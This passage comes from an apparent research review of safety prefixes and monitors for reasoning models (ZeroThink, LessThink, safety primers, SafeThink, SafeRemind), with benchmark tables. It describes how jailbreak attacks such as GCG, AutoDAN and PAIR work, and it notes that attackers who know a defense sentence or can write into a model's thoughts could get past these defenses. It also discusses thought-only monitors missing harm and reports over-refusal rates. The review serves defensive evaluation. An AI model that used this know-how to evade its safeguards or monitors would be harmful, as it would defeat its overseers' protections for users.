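| R1-7B | 49.6 | 89.2 | 64.0 | 29% | 91% |
| R1-8B | 48.8 | 96.8 | 70.8 | 43% | 96% |
| R1-14B | 54.8 | 97.6 | 81.2 | 58% | 99% |
| R1-32B | 57.2 | 98.8 | 92.4 | 82% | 99% |
| R1-70B | 67.2 | 98.8 | 94.8 | 84% | 99% |

ZeroThink held up well. Its worst result was on R1-7B, which still gave 27 unsafe responses, while R1-32B and R1-70B gave three each.

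LessThink lost most of its benefit on R1-7B when requests were disguised. With LessThink, 94.2% of that model's responses to direct requests were safe, but only 64% of its responses to disguised ones were, compared with about 50% by default. The larger models kept much more of the benefit, and R1-32B and R1-70B came within about 6 points of their ZeroThink scores.

The two prefixes differ only in LessThink's stock sentence, so that sentence must explain the 25-point gap on R1-7B. It includes the words "I can answer it", which favour answering. When a request is openly dangerous, the model's tendency to refuse may be strong enough to override those words. Disguising the request weakens that tendency, and the sentence may then be enough to make a small model comply. Nobody seems to have tested this, though it would be easy to swap in a neutral sentence of the same length.

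By default, R1-1.5B was safe on only 19.2% of direct requests but 48.8% of disguised ones. This doesn't mean that it resists jailbreaks, because a long, convoluted prompt can confuse a weak model or lead it to write a harmless story. Kim and colleagues found something similar when they used four jailbreak methods on R1-7B. Three of the four raised the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 judged safe, from 53% to between 57% and 68%, even though stock refusal phrases became rarer under all four. The jailbreaks had little to add because R1-7B already complied with about half of the plain requests.

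ZeroThink's gain on disguised requests also depends less on having no thoughts to judge. When Jiang and colleagues judged thoughts and answers separately, only 8.1% of responses on WildJailbreak combined unsafe thoughts with a safe answer, compared with 22.4% on StrongReject. ZeroThink raised the distillations' average score by about 41 points, so most of that gain must come from safer answers. About 12% of the thinking blocks judged safe on WildJailbreak led to an unsafe answer, against 4% on StrongReject, so a monitor that reads only the thoughts would miss more of the harm.

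### Five attempts at the same prompt

To test safety across repeated attempts, Jiang and colleagues sampled five responses to each of 50 WildJailbreak prompts at a temperature of 0.6. Each cell shows Safe@1 followed by Safe@5, which requires all five responses to be safe.

| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B | 49.6 / 36.0 | 93.2 / 86.0 | 57.6 / 40.0 |
| R1-7B | 48.4 / 28.0 | 92.4 / 84.0 | 58.4 / 40.0 |
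| R1-8B | 51.6 / 34.0 | 94.0 / 82.0 | 59.2 / 46.0 |
| R1-14B | 60.0 / 42.0 | 98.0 / 96.0 | 76.4 / 62.0 |
| R1-32B | 53.6 / 38.0 | 98.0 / 94.0 | 94.0 / 86.0 |
| R1-70B | 71.6 / 52.0 | 99.6 / 98.0 | 98.0 / 96.0 |

With ZeroThink, R1-7B gave 19 unsafe responses out of 250. These came from 8 of the 50 prompts, so Safe@5 was 84.0%. If every prompt carried the same risk and each attempt were independent, roughly 16 prompts would have drawn at least one unsafe response, and Safe@5 would have been about 67% (0.924 to the fifth power).

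The failures cluster on particular prompts. ConsSafe@5, which counts a prompt as safe if most of its five responses are, was 94.0%, so three prompts drew at least three unsafe responses each. The other five prompts with failures drew one or two each, so the three worst account for between 9 and 14 of the 19 failures. If every prompt carried the same risk, we would expect only 0.2 prompts to have three or more failures.

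In general, if *u*ᵢ is the chance that one response to prompt *i* is unsafe, the expected Safe@K over *n* prompts is

[(1 − *u*₁)^*K* + … + (1 − *u*ₙ)^*K*] / *n*

For a given average risk, Safe@K is lowest when all the prompts are equally risky. It rises further above the independent estimate as the risk concentrates on fewer prompts.

Clustering changes how likely a persistent user is to get an unsafe response. If every prompt had a 7.6% failure rate, a user who sent any one of them 30 times would have about a 91% chance of getting an unsafe response. With clustered failures, many prompts may never produce one however often the user repeats them, while a few produce one more than half the time. The 92.4% average doesn't distinguish these cases, but an operator can find the prompts that fail often by sampling several responses to each prompt in a test set.

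Limiting retries does little to stop a prompt that usually works the first time. Sampling several responses and releasing a safe one also fails if the model almost never writes a safe one. *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* found that safe next reasoning steps were this rare under image-based jailbreaks. The bigger risk is a user who disguises a harmful request in many different ways, because each new prompt is another chance to find a weakness.

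Five attempts can also miss rare failures. A prompt that draws an unsafe response 2% of the time has a 90% chance of passing five attempts but a 13% chance of passing 100. Because the test used 50 prompts, the standard error on the 84.0% is about 5 points.

LessThink offered much less protection. R1-7B's Safe@5 rose from 28.0% to 40.0% (14 to 20 prompts), a difference that chance could explain. On the 60 direct requests, LessThink had raised Safe@5 from 15.0% to 76.7%.

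Safety also depends on the sampling temperature. With no prefix, R1-7B's Safe@5 fell from 30% to below 20% as Jiang and colleagues raised the temperature to 1.2. At temperature zero, a user gains nothing by repeating a prompt unchanged. The team tested only single-turn conversations in English, and each of the five attempts started afresh, so the results don't cover a user who argues with a refusal.

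### Jailbreak tests of safety primers

There is less evidence on how well primers work against jailbreaks. Jeung and colleagues ran five kinds of jailbreak test on the fine-tuned SafePath and other trained defenses, but not on ZS-SafePath. The most direct evidence on "Let's think about safety first" comes from Ri and colleagues, who tested it on four newer models. It cut attack success by 15 to 57% on mostly disguised prompts.

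*The Cost of Thinking* tested another untrained sentence on R1-1.5B and R1-8B, a first-person commitment to "first determine whether the user's input is safe" and to refuse immediately if it isn't. This is closer to a rule than a general reminder. The method adds a think tag and the sentence to the input instead of prefilling the output, on the theory that the model will treat the sentence as its own thought. It may therefore work partly as a reminder in the prompt.

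The test used four attacks. GCG searches for a string of apparent gibberish to add to a request, and AutoDAN evolves readable prompts through repeated selection. ICA shows the model an example of compliance, and Virtual Context misuses special tokens. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful instructions, without and with the sentence.

| Attack | R1-1.5B | R1-8B |
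|---|---|---|
| GCG | 86.2 → 1.5 | 39.0 → 1.0 |
| ICA | 86.4 → 8.0 | 43.5 → 1.5 |
| AutoDAN | 89.2 → 42.0 | 58.6 → 12.5 |
| Virtual Context | 92.0 → 1.7 | 29.4 → 3.3 |

These reductions are large, except for AutoDAN on the smaller model. With the same sentence, AutoDAN still succeeded 58.3% of the time against R1-1.5B on HarmBench, compared with 10.8% against R1-8B.

There are three reasons to be cautious about these numbers. A response counted as harmful only if three language models all judged it harmful, which keeps the rates low. R1-8B's undefended AutoDAN rate is exactly 58.6% on both benchmarks, and each of the paper's four Qwen3 models also has the same rate on both, which suggests a copying error. Most importantly, the paper doesn't test harmless requests, and a sentence that promises immediate refusal could produce these results by making the models refuse nearly everything.

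The prefilled sentence did better than adding "Please output a safe answer" to the prompt in seven of the eight AdvBench comparisons. The two differed in wording as well as position, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

The paper also reports how often the models' thoughts contained phrases that show an explicit safety check. For the R1 distillations, 35% of thoughts contained such a phrase with the sentence, compared with under 1% without it. Attack success fell by much more than a third in most cases, so either many refusals came without an explicit check or the list of phrases missed many checks.

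A model can also notice the danger and comply anyway. In *Self-Guard*, Zheng, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3 models by placing a reminder to be responsible in the system prompt and after the user's request. On Qwen3-8B, the reminder cut attack success from 40.3% to 10.4% on WildJailbreak and from 52.2% to 19.2% on FORTRESS, a set of prompts about national security and public safety.

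Zheng and colleagues compared how often Qwen3-14B used words such as "harmful" or "illegal" in its thoughts with how often it refused. With the reminder, it used such words almost every time but didn't refuse as often. In one example, a user wanted a blog post that recommended an essential oil for schizophrenia and played down the need for professional help. The model wrote in its thoughts that it shouldn't spread misleading information, but it looked for a compromise and produced the post. A primer that only raises the topic of safety could fail in the same way.

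### Fixed prompts and adapted attacks

WildJailbreak is a fixed set of prompts created before anyone chose a prefix, so they weren't designed to exploit that prefix's weaknesses. An adapted attack searches for prompts that work with the defense in place. A test that uses GCG or AutoDAN isn't necessarily adapted, because researchers can run the search against an undefended model and then reuse the resulting prompts on a defended one.

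| Test | Defense | How the jailbreak prompts were chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | ZeroThink and LessThink | Fixed set |
| Ri and colleagues | ZS-SafePath | Fixed sets |
| *The Cost of Thinking* | Promise to check and refuse | Four attacks, with no sign of a new search against the defense |
| Kim and colleagues | Reminder inserted during the thoughts | Three attacks searched against undefended R1-7B; one used a fixed template |
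| Zheng and colleagues | Reminder in the prompt | Two fixed sets, plus GCG and PAIR |
| Jeung and colleagues | Fine-tuned SafePath | Four fixed tests, plus PAIR run against the model under test |

PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite a prompt based on the target model's answers. Zheng and colleagues classify it as adaptive, but they also list it among their datasets, so they may have used stored prompts. In Jeung and colleagues' tests, where PAIR could adjust to the defended model, it was the most successful of the five attacks on the fine-tuned SafePath.

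No untrained prefix seems to have been tested against an attack clearly adapted to it, so the published results show how the prefixes fare against attackers who don't know about them. An attacker who knows the exact sentence and has the model's weights could include that sentence when searching for a jailbreak, and would probably succeed more often. We don't know how much more often, and can't infer it from ZeroThink's 99%, which was measured on fixed prompts.

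Attackers can also exploit short thinking in some models. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini with prompts meant to make them think less. The attack greatly reduced o1-mini's thinking and made it more vulnerable, while o1-preview was much more robust. A prefix like ZeroThink could similarly weaken a model that depends on its thoughts to resist attacks.

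All these defenses also assume that no one but the operator can insert text into the thinking block. Anyone else who can do so can work against the reminder. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that the R1 distillations' robustness to harmful text in the prompt did not carry over to harmful text in their thoughts.

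## Do the effects transfer to other models?

Most of the evidence on ZeroThink, LessThink and safety primers comes from the R1 distillations. Whether these prefixes would help with a different model depends on both the prefix and the model.

Within the R1 family, all three prefixes lowered harm scores at every size tested and on both Qwen and Llama base models, although R1-1.5B gained least from a primer. This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of models suggests, because DeepSeek trained them all on R1's outputs, so they learned the same style of thinking, use of the tags and ways of refusing. An opening works to the extent that it is more common before safe answers than before harmful ones. If R1 tended to mention safety early when it was about to refuse, every distillation could have picked up that association from the same text. The results on two base families make it unlikely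 that the effect is specific to Qwen or Llama, but they don't show that it would appear in a model that learned to reason from another source.

### Models that reason about images

*Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* tested the prefixes on six open models that accept both images and text and write out their reasoning before answering. The main test was JailbreakV-28K, which pairs jailbreak text with images such as random noise, blank pictures and ordinary photographs. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

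| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | ZS-SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 50.62 | 40.24 | 39.18 | 34.68 |
| OpenVLThinker | 45.69 | 21.25 | 19.89 | 19.44 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 20.38 | 14.85 | 18.16 | 18.31 |
| Vision-R1 | 41.84 | 27.05 | 28.34 | 35.88 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 63.33 | 44.98 | 50.78 | 52.12 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 42.21 | 38.20 | 34.35 | 30.11 |
| Mean | 44.01 | 31.09 | 31.78 | 31.75 |

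One passage of the paper puts the primer's mean at 33.40%, but the six scores support the lower figure.

All three prefixes lowered attack success on every model, each by an average of 28 to 29%. ZeroThink's effect was smaller than when Jiang and colleagues tried it on WildJailbreak with the R1 distillations, where it removed about 90% of the unsafe responses. The effects also varied widely between models. All three prefixes more than halved attack success on OpenVLThinker, while the primer lowered VLAA-Thinker's rate by only a tenth. ZeroThink did best on three of the models and the primer on the other three.

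The primer's effect also depends on the style of jailbreak. On Vision-R1, it cut the success rate of logic-based jailbreaks from 49.7% to 36.8%, averaged over the four kinds of image. The average for prompts that try to persuade the model rose from 34.4% to 37.0%, so the primer gave no protection against them.

The images in JailbreakV-28K add little to the request, whereas Hades puts part of the harm in the image. Its images are generated to match a harmful instruction. Some have the instruction written on them, and some are altered to make a harmful response more likely. The prefixes' results differed on Hades.

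| Model | Default | ZeroThink | LessThink | ZS-SafePath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Onevision | 69.07 | 62.04 | 57.82 | 50.18 |
| OpenVLThinker | 66.67 | 47.02 | 34.22 | 29.16 |
| VLAA-Thinker | 28.67 | 25.51 | 24.49 | 23.60 |
| Vision-R1 | 61.96 | 60.98 | 61.07 | 55.87 |
| LlamaV-o1 | 66.80 | 61.38 | 56.22 | 35.82 |
| LLaVA-CoT | 26.85 | 27.11 | 13.29 | 10.71 |

The primer had the lowest attack success rate on all six models. On average, it reduced the rate by 36%, compared with 23% for LessThink and 11% for ZeroThink. ZeroThink left LLaVA-CoT's average nearly unchanged, but attack success roughly doubled on the plain generated pictures, from 17% to 33%, and fell on the altered pictures, from 31% to 23%. The increase on the plain pictures occurred in all five categories of harm.

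Truncated thinking also raised Vision-R1's attack success rate on FigStep, which presents harmful requests as text in images. The rate rose from 37.2% to 44.2% with ZeroThink and 45.6% with LessThink, but fell to 28.6% with the primer. Every category score is a multiple of 2%, which suggests 50 prompts in each of the ten categories. With 500 prompts, the standard error of these differences is about 3 points, so the increases are probably not due to chance.

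When a request is in an image, the model has to work out what the request is before it can recognize the danger. Perhaps truncation removes this step, while a primer keeps it and directs it towards safety. This would explain why the primer does relatively better when the harmful request is in an image, although the paper didn't test the idea.

A primer can fail even when the model understands the request. In one example, an image referred to drug trafficking and the user asked for steps to do this "securely". In its thoughts, after the safety sentence, the model called trafficking a serious crime and then set out steps. The word "securely" may have helped the attack by prompting the model to think about the trafficker's safety.

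### Why ZeroThink does so little here

Jiang and colleagues attributed ZeroThink's success to an instinct for safety that a model's thoughts override. R1-Onevision allows a test of this in another model, because it was made by training Qwen2.5-VL to reason and results are available for both. On Hades, attacks succeeded 19.13% of the time against Qwen2.5-VL and 69.07% of the time against R1-Onevision. If the thoughts alone had caused this increase, skipping them should have reversed most of it, but the rate fell only to 62.04%, about 7 of the 50 points.

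The lay summary of *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps Away* describes the models' sense of right and wrong as buried rather than erased. If so, removing the thoughts isn't enough to uncover it in R1-Onevision. Its training seems to have changed how the model answers as well as how it thinks.

R1-Onevision might also have kept reasoning after the closing tag, as R1-8B seems to have done on mathematics problems. ZeroThink cut R1-Onevision's average response time only from 7.6 seconds to 6.7. But it more than halved the response times of Vision-R1 and LlamaV-o1, and about 61% of Hades attacks still succeeded on each, so those two models produced harmful content even when they wrote much less.

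### What changed besides the model

The multimodal tests differ from those on the R1 distillations in several ways. They used different prompts, which came with images. GPT-4 judged the responses, whereas Jiang and colleagues had used Llama Guard. An attack counted as a success if any of three sampled responses contained harm in either the thoughts or the answer.

Every rate is higher than it would be for a single response, because an attack counts as successful if any of three sampled responses is harmful. If all prompts carried the same risk and the samples were independent, the mean rates on JailbreakV-28K, 44.01% without ZeroThink and 31.09% with it, would correspond to single-response rates of 17.6% and 11.7%. ZeroThink would then have reduced the rate by 34% instead of 29%.

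The true single-response rates depend on how many of the three samples were unsafe in each failure, but they must lie between a third of the reported rates and the full reported rates. The assumption most favorable to ZeroThink is that every default failure affected all three samples and every ZeroThink failure only one. Even then, ZeroThink would have cut the single-response rate by 76%, still short of 90%. Jiang and colleagues' repeated sampling supports the same conclusion. Across the six distillations, ZeroThink reduced the share of WildJailbreak prompts with at least one unsafe response in five from 62% to 10%.

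The rule about thoughts can't explain the weak result either, because it favors ZeroThink, which leaves no thoughts to judge. Comparing only the answers would probably have put the primer ahead on JailbreakV-28K.

If GPT-4, the judge, flagged some safe responses as harmful under every condition, the percentage reductions could look smaller than they were. But with the paper's own defense, SafeThink, it counted attacks as successful on only 5.30% of prompts, so it probably raised few false alarms. If false alarms made up 5.3 percentage points of every mean, ZeroThink's reduction would rise from 29% to 33%.

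The remaining possible explanations are the prompts, the images and the models, and we can't separate their effects using these results. Because the pictures in JailbreakV-28K add little, researchers could easily narrow this down by giving R1-7B only the text. If ZeroThink again removed most of the harm, the models or the images would explain the difference.

A primer lowered attack success on all six models in both tables, and this is the finding that transfers best. In the R1 results, ZeroThink nearly eliminated harmful answers and clearly outperformed the primer, but neither finding transfers. An operator who adopted ZeroThink because of those results could make a multimodal model less safe against some attacks.

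The paper also tested AdaShield, a reminder in the prompt that tells the model to check the image for harmful content and to answer "I am sorry" if it finds any. Mean attack success was about 28% on JailbreakV-28K and 24% on Hades, lower than with the primer (32% and 34%). This reverses the result on R1-32B, where the Thinking Intervention sentence did better than a reminder in the prompt. The wording could explain the reversal, because AdaShield is much longer than the primer and explicitly tells the model to refuse. Someone without prefill access may therefore lose little by using a prompt instead.

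### Newer open models

Ri and colleagues compared nine defenses on Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B. Six of the defenses change the model's weights. The other three, including ZS-SafePath, act while the model generates text. The comparison did not include ZeroThink or LessThink.

The two competing methods that require no training are more complicated than the primer. PSR (progressive self-reflection) pauses every 32 tokens and prompts the model to classify the text so far as harmful or harmless. If the result is "harmful", the software discards the latest tokens and tries again. SafeRemind, by Kim and colleagues, inserts reminders at certain points in the model's thoughts. In each table cell, the first figure is the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered, and the second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it refused. Lower is better for both.

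| Model | Default | ZS-SafePath | PSR | SafeRemind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9 / 6.0 | 68.2 / 13.5 | 86.9 / 6.1 | 80.8 / 11.0 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6 / 21.2 | 30.7 / 49.1 | 38.0 / 43.5 | 32.5 / 44.9 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3 / 38.5 | 31.9 / 71.9 | 32.7 / 70.6 | 33.3 / 70.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5 / 44.9 | 22.5 / 48.8 | 29.8 / 42.7 | 21.3 / 49.2 |

The simplest method, a five-word prefill, reduced harmful answers the most on three of the four models and was nearly the best on the fourth. On the three models where it did best, it also caused the most refusals of harmless prompts.

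The results differ much more between models than between methods. On Phi-4-Reasoning, all three methods scored within 1.5 points of one another on both measures, even though one adds a single sentence at the start and another interrupts the model every 32 tokens. The methods were also fairly close on Olmo. The effect of a safety reminder seems to depend more on the model's training than on how the reminder is inserted. An operator therefore learns more from quickly testing their own model than from reading a comparison of methods on a different one.

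Percentage reductions make the primer's effect on Qwen3-8B look weaker than it is. The identity that relates a prefill to the harmful rate works on odds, so a fairer comparison divides the odds of a harmful answer without the primer by the odds with it:

[*H*₀ / (1 − *H*₀)] / [*H*₁ / (1 − *H*₁)]

Here *H*₀ is the harmful rate by default and *H*₁ is the rate with the primer. For Qwen3-8B the ratio is 3.1, higher than the 2.2 to 2.5 for the larger R1 distillations on BeaverTails. Its harmful rate fell by only 22% because it started so high. The ratio is 5.4 for Olmo, 1.9 for Phi and 1.2 for GPT-OSS-20B. By this measure, the primer's effect transferred fully to Qwen3-8B and Olmo, partly to Phi and hardly at all to GPT-OSS-20B. The comparison with the R1 distillations is rough because the prompts differ from those in BeaverTails.

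GPT-OSS may respond so little to the primer because it usually considers whether a request is allowed early in its thinking anyway, so the primer adds nothing. It is the only one of the four models that tended to refuse more often with thinking on. This explanation is a guess, and one could check it by counting how often safety comes up in the first few sentences of its thinking without a primer.

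GPT-OSS also marks its thoughts differently, with an analysis channel followed by a final channel instead of think tags. An operator has to find the right place for the prefill in each model's format. A misplaced prefill could have little effect for reasons unrelated to safety.

Trained defenses transferred to GPT-OSS worse than the primer did. Four of the six made it answer more harmful prompts. Fine-tuning on STAR-1, the set of about 1,000 safety examples behind STAR1-32B, raised the share of harmful prompts it answered from 26.5% to 71.7%. Training on another model's reasoning probably overwrote some of GPT-OSS's existing safety training. A prefill can't do that kind of lasting damage, because removing it restores the model's original behavior.

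The closest evidence on truncated thinking comes from Ri and colleagues, who found that skipping the thoughts changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. In Chen and colleagues' test of R1-7B, skipping the thoughts (ZeroThink) lowered attack success on WildJailbreak by 55 points. ZeroThink should therefore have a much smaller effect on the newer models, and it would probably increase harmful compliance on GPT-OSS.

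These four models all date from 2025. Ri and colleagues also studied the newer Qwen3.5-9B, but only how its hidden states separate refusals from compliance, so the comparison of defenses doesn't include it.

### How much room is left?

A prefix can only prevent harmful answers that a model would otherwise have given. The table shows how much this room for improvement varies with the prompts, using figures from Ri and colleagues' appendix for the percentage of harmful prompts that each model answered with no defense.

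| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Olmo-3-7B-Think | Phi-4-Reasoning | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.9 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| StrongReject | 30.1 | 17.3 | 11.1 | 10.4 |
| HarmBench | 57.2 | 49.4 | 8.9 | 12.8 |
| WildJailbreak | 85.7 | 68.0 | 47.6 | 23.0 |
| FORTRESS | 91.2 | 88.7 | 51.1 | 44.9 |

According to the paper's text, Phi and GPT-OSS answered under 2% of AdvBench and StrongReject prompts, which contradicts these figures. Either way, the two models refuse most harmful requests made directly, without help. Llama Guard classified R1-7B's responses to 63.6% of StrongReject prompts as unsafe.

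We would learn very little from repeating the R1 experiments on such models. Suppose a primer halved GPT-OSS's StrongReject rate, from 10.4% to 5.2%. On the 60 requests that Jeung and colleagues used, that is a difference of about three responses. The standard error of the difference would be about 5 percentage points, as large as the effect, so the test could easily miss the improvement.

Wrongful refusals could still increase a lot, though. On XSTest's safe requests, Phi refuses 11.1% by default and GPT-OSS 7.9%, so each answers around nine in ten. Adding a primer to every request could at most remove the 4% of answers on AdvBench that are harmful, while putting all of those correct answers at some risk. The tests of the primer on these models used harmless prompts chosen to provoke refusals, so it is unknown how many correct answers would be lost in practice. The losses should be much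 smaller on ordinary requests.

The primer barely helped GPT-OSS on disguised requests, even though there was room for improvement. The model answered 23.0% of WildJailbreak requests and 44.9% of FORTRESS requests.

### Closed models

Outsiders mostly lack prefill access to closed models, so usually only the provider can test ZeroThink, LessThink or a primer on them.

Outsiders can still test a safety reminder in the prompt and, where the provider offers a setting for it, a reduced amount of thinking. Neither is a substitute for the prefix. A reminder in the prompt is an instruction from someone else rather than part of the model's thoughts, and a low thinking setting may shorten the thoughts without removing them. A separate filter might also block a response before it reaches the tester, who would then wrongly count it as a refusal by the model. If the provider hides the thoughts, the tester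 can judge only the answers, so the scores wouldn't be comparable with joint scores for open models.

GPT-OSS-20B may not represent OpenAI's closed reasoning models, because a 20-billion-parameter model with open weights may differ from them in training as well as size. If those models do resemble it, a primer would do little for them and truncated thinking might do harm. Ri and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only open models of moderate size. They cite earlier work in which larger models remained unreliable, which is a reason not to assume that scale solves the problem, but isn't evidence of how large models respond to a prefilled sentence. The largest model in any of the prefix experiments described so far is R1-70B, about a tenth the size of the full R1.

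A provider would also need a large test. Suppose a closed model answers 2% of a set of harmful prompts and a primer halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual 5% significance level, the provider would need about 2,300 prompts with the primer and another 2,300 without it. Using the same prompts in both conditions or choosing jailbreaks that succeed more often could reduce that number.

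## What is gained by triggering the reminder on demand, or by training it in?

A prefilled primer appears once in every conversation, whether or not the request is harmful. Software could instead monitor the model's thoughts and insert a reminder only when they look unsafe. A developer could also fine-tune the model to write the reminder itself when a prompt is harmful. Both options take more work than prefilling one sentence, so they are worthwhile only if they make the model safer or if they reduce accuracy less and cause fewer refusals of harmless requests.

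### A safety model that checks each step

SafeThink, the defense in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*, uses a second model as a monitor. For each step of the reasoning, it works like this:

1. The reasoning model proposes its next step.
2. Llama Guard 3 reads the request and the thoughts so far, including the proposed step, and gives them a safety score between −1 and 1.
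3. If the score is 0 or higher, the software keeps the step.
4. If the score is below 0, the software rejects the step, inserts "Wait, think safely" and samples the step again, with three candidates in the main experiments.

On JailbreakV-28K, SafeThink cut the mean attack success rate across the six multimodal models from 44.01% to 5.30%, while the fixed primer cut it only to 31.75%. The gap was wider on some image-based attacks. On Hades, R1-Onevision's rate fell from 69.07% to 5.65% with SafeThink, but only to 50.18% with the primer.

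Unlike a prefix, SafeThink can repeat its reminder. The primer failed on the request about hiding malicious code. With SafeThink, the model followed the first "Wait, think safely" with "perhaps as a metaphor for embedding a payload", and refused only after a second reminder.

Reminders in the first one to three steps usually bring most of the benefit, so an operator might be able to switch the monitor off after the third step.

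The paper also uses this result to explain why SafeThink barely affects reasoning. Let *d*ₜ be the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the model's next step with the reminder and without it. If the software steers the first *m* steps, the total change in the distribution of thoughts is at most

*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₘ

Steering fewer steps means fewer terms, although a single term can still be large. A simpler explanation for the nearly unchanged MathVista accuracy is that a safety model is unlikely to reject steps in a math problem.

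### How much is due to the words?

SafeThink adds a monitor, repeated sampling and a reminder to an undefended model. Repeated sampling alone can't explain the result, since it failed without the reminder. Reminders that didn't mention safety also failed, so the safety wording is necessary in this procedure.

Still, the words may not explain the whole gap between 31.75% and 5.30%. The fixed primer also mentions safety, but it has no monitor to reject a bad step or call for another reminder. Prefilling "Wait, think safely" once, with no monitor, would be a fairer test of the words.

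The monitor might also be effective without any reminder. In a side experiment, VLAA-Thinker generated 20 responses to each of 500 JailbreakV-28K prompts. Llama Guard 3 scored the responses, and GPT-4 judged whether they were safe. GPT-4 classified about 90% of the responses that scored above the threshold as safe. If an operator released only the responses above the threshold and replaced the rest with a stock refusal, at most about 10% of the responses users received would be harmful.

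This ceiling isn't directly comparable with SafeThink's 5.30%, for which an attack counts as successful if any of three responses is harmful. VLAA-Thinker was also the safest of the six models on these prompts to begin with. Still, a plain filter is an obvious alternative, and the paper mainly compares SafeThink with ZeroThink, LessThink, the primer and AdaShield, none of which uses a safety model.

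SafeThink should do less harm than a filter when the monitor flags a harmless request, because the model gets a reminder and can still answer. How often this happens is unclear, because MathVista tests reasoning rather than harmless questions that sound dangerous, which are the most likely to set off the monitor. Even on MathVista, making the monitor stricter by raising its threshold from 0 to 0.3 lowered R1-Onevision's accuracy from 65.0% to 61.4% and LlamaV-o1's from 64.7% to 60.5%.

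The results don't depend on one particular monitor. Replacing Llama Guard 3 with Qwen-Guard-3 changed attack success on LlamaV-o1 from 5.74% to 4.82%. But the reminder phrase came from a search on 500 samples that the paper describes as held out, drawn from the same four benchmarks as the final tests, so it may suit these kinds of attack better than others. The operator also has to run a second model with about as many parameters as several of the models it monitors.

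### A reminder triggered by confidence

Kim and colleagues avoid the second model by using a signal that the reasoning model already produces. Their method, SafeRemind, measures the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵥ log *p*ᵥ

Here *p*ᵥ is the probability of token *v*, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Entropy is low when one token has most of the probability. If only two tokens were possible, with probabilities of 80% and 20%, *H* would be about 0.5 (using natural logarithms).

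SafeRemind checks the entropy at each line break in the thoughts. The first time the entropy is below 0.5, it inserts a reminder that begins "Wait, is this request potentially harmful?" By default, it inserts at most one reminder per response. The reminder is much longer than the primers, with a list of 14 kinds of content that the model must not help with and a warning that adding a disclaimer may not be enough. The list closely follows Llama Guard 3's categories of harm, which may make the method look better than it is, since Llama Guard 3 is one of the judges.

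The low-entropy trigger is based on R1-7B's responses to 100 harmful requests, of which 87 were usable. GPT-4.1 labelled each paragraph of the model's thoughts as harmful, safe, neutral or questioning the request's safety. Questioning paragraphs made up 15% of the thoughts behind safe answers and 4% of those behind unsafe ones. Entropy averaged 1.30 just before questioning paragraphs and about 1.47 before the others. Kim and colleagues interpret low entropy as a sign that the model has committed to a decision, and insert a question at that point to make it reconsider.

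The evidence for this interpretation is weak. Average entropy was 1.45 before harmful paragraphs and 1.48 before safe ones, so entropy hardly distinguishes harmful reasoning from safe reasoning. The trigger detects confidence, and a model can be just as confident when its reasoning is harmless.

Kim and colleagues compared the triggered reminder with fixed ones on R1-7B. The safety column is based on 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench, and the refusal column on the 250 harmless requests in XSTest. All figures are percentages.

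| Reminder | Harmful requests: judged safe | Harmless requests: refused | MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.0 | 4.4 | 88.4 |
| Fixed, in the prompt | 86.0 | 29.2 | 63.2 |
| Fixed, in the thoughts | 100.0 | 31.6 | 79.6 |
| Fixed, in the answer | 99.0 | 23.6 | 74.4 |
| Triggered by low entropy | 90.0 | 19.2 | 86.2 |

The trigger mainly reduces the reminder's side effects. Compared with a fixed reminder in the thoughts, it led to 31 fewer refusals of harmless requests and 33 more correct answers in mathematics, but 10 more unsafe responses. (The paper's text reports a 14-point loss in mathematics for the fixed reminder in the thoughts, but that figure is for the fixed reminder in the answer.) The refusal rates are probably too high in every row, because the software counted any response containing a word such as "illegal" or "unethical" as a refusal, which could easily include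 a helpful answer about drug laws.

An operator can adjust SafeRemind's settings to trade safety against refusals. With up to four reminders per response, the share of responses judged safe rose to 97.0%, but refusals of harmless requests also rose, to 24.4%. That safety score is slightly below the fixed reminder's, which came with more refusals.

It is unclear whether entropy makes the timing work, because the comparison has no control in which the same reminder appears once at a random line break. If that control did equally well, the advantage would come from using one reminder partway through the thoughts, not from detecting a decision.

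On HarmBench, SafeRemind also raised the share of responses judged safe in other models, from 64.5% to 100% for R1-32B and from 78.5% to 98.5% for QwQ-32B. Under four jailbreak methods, 88% to 97% of R1-7B's responses were safe with SafeRemind, compared with 44% to 68% without it. However, the attacks had been prepared against the undefended model.

However, when Ri and colleagues compared SafeRemind with the five-word primer on four newer models, SafeRemind had no clear advantage. A long reminder triggered on demand may therefore work little better than a short one at the start.

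### Training the model to write the primer

SafePath, the fine-tuned version of "Let's think about safety first", puts the reminder into the model's weights. Jeung and colleagues took harmful prompts from WildJailbreak and trained the model to begin its thoughts with the primer. If *x* is a harmful prompt and *s*₁ to *s*₈ are the primer's eight tokens, the training minimizes

−[log P(*s*₁ | *x*) + log P(*s*₂ | *x*, *s*₁) + … + log P(*s*₈ | *x*, *s*₁ … *s*₇)]

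This formula doesn't depend on the later thoughts or the answer. The model gets no example of a refusal and no closing think tag, so it has to continue from the sentence in its own way.

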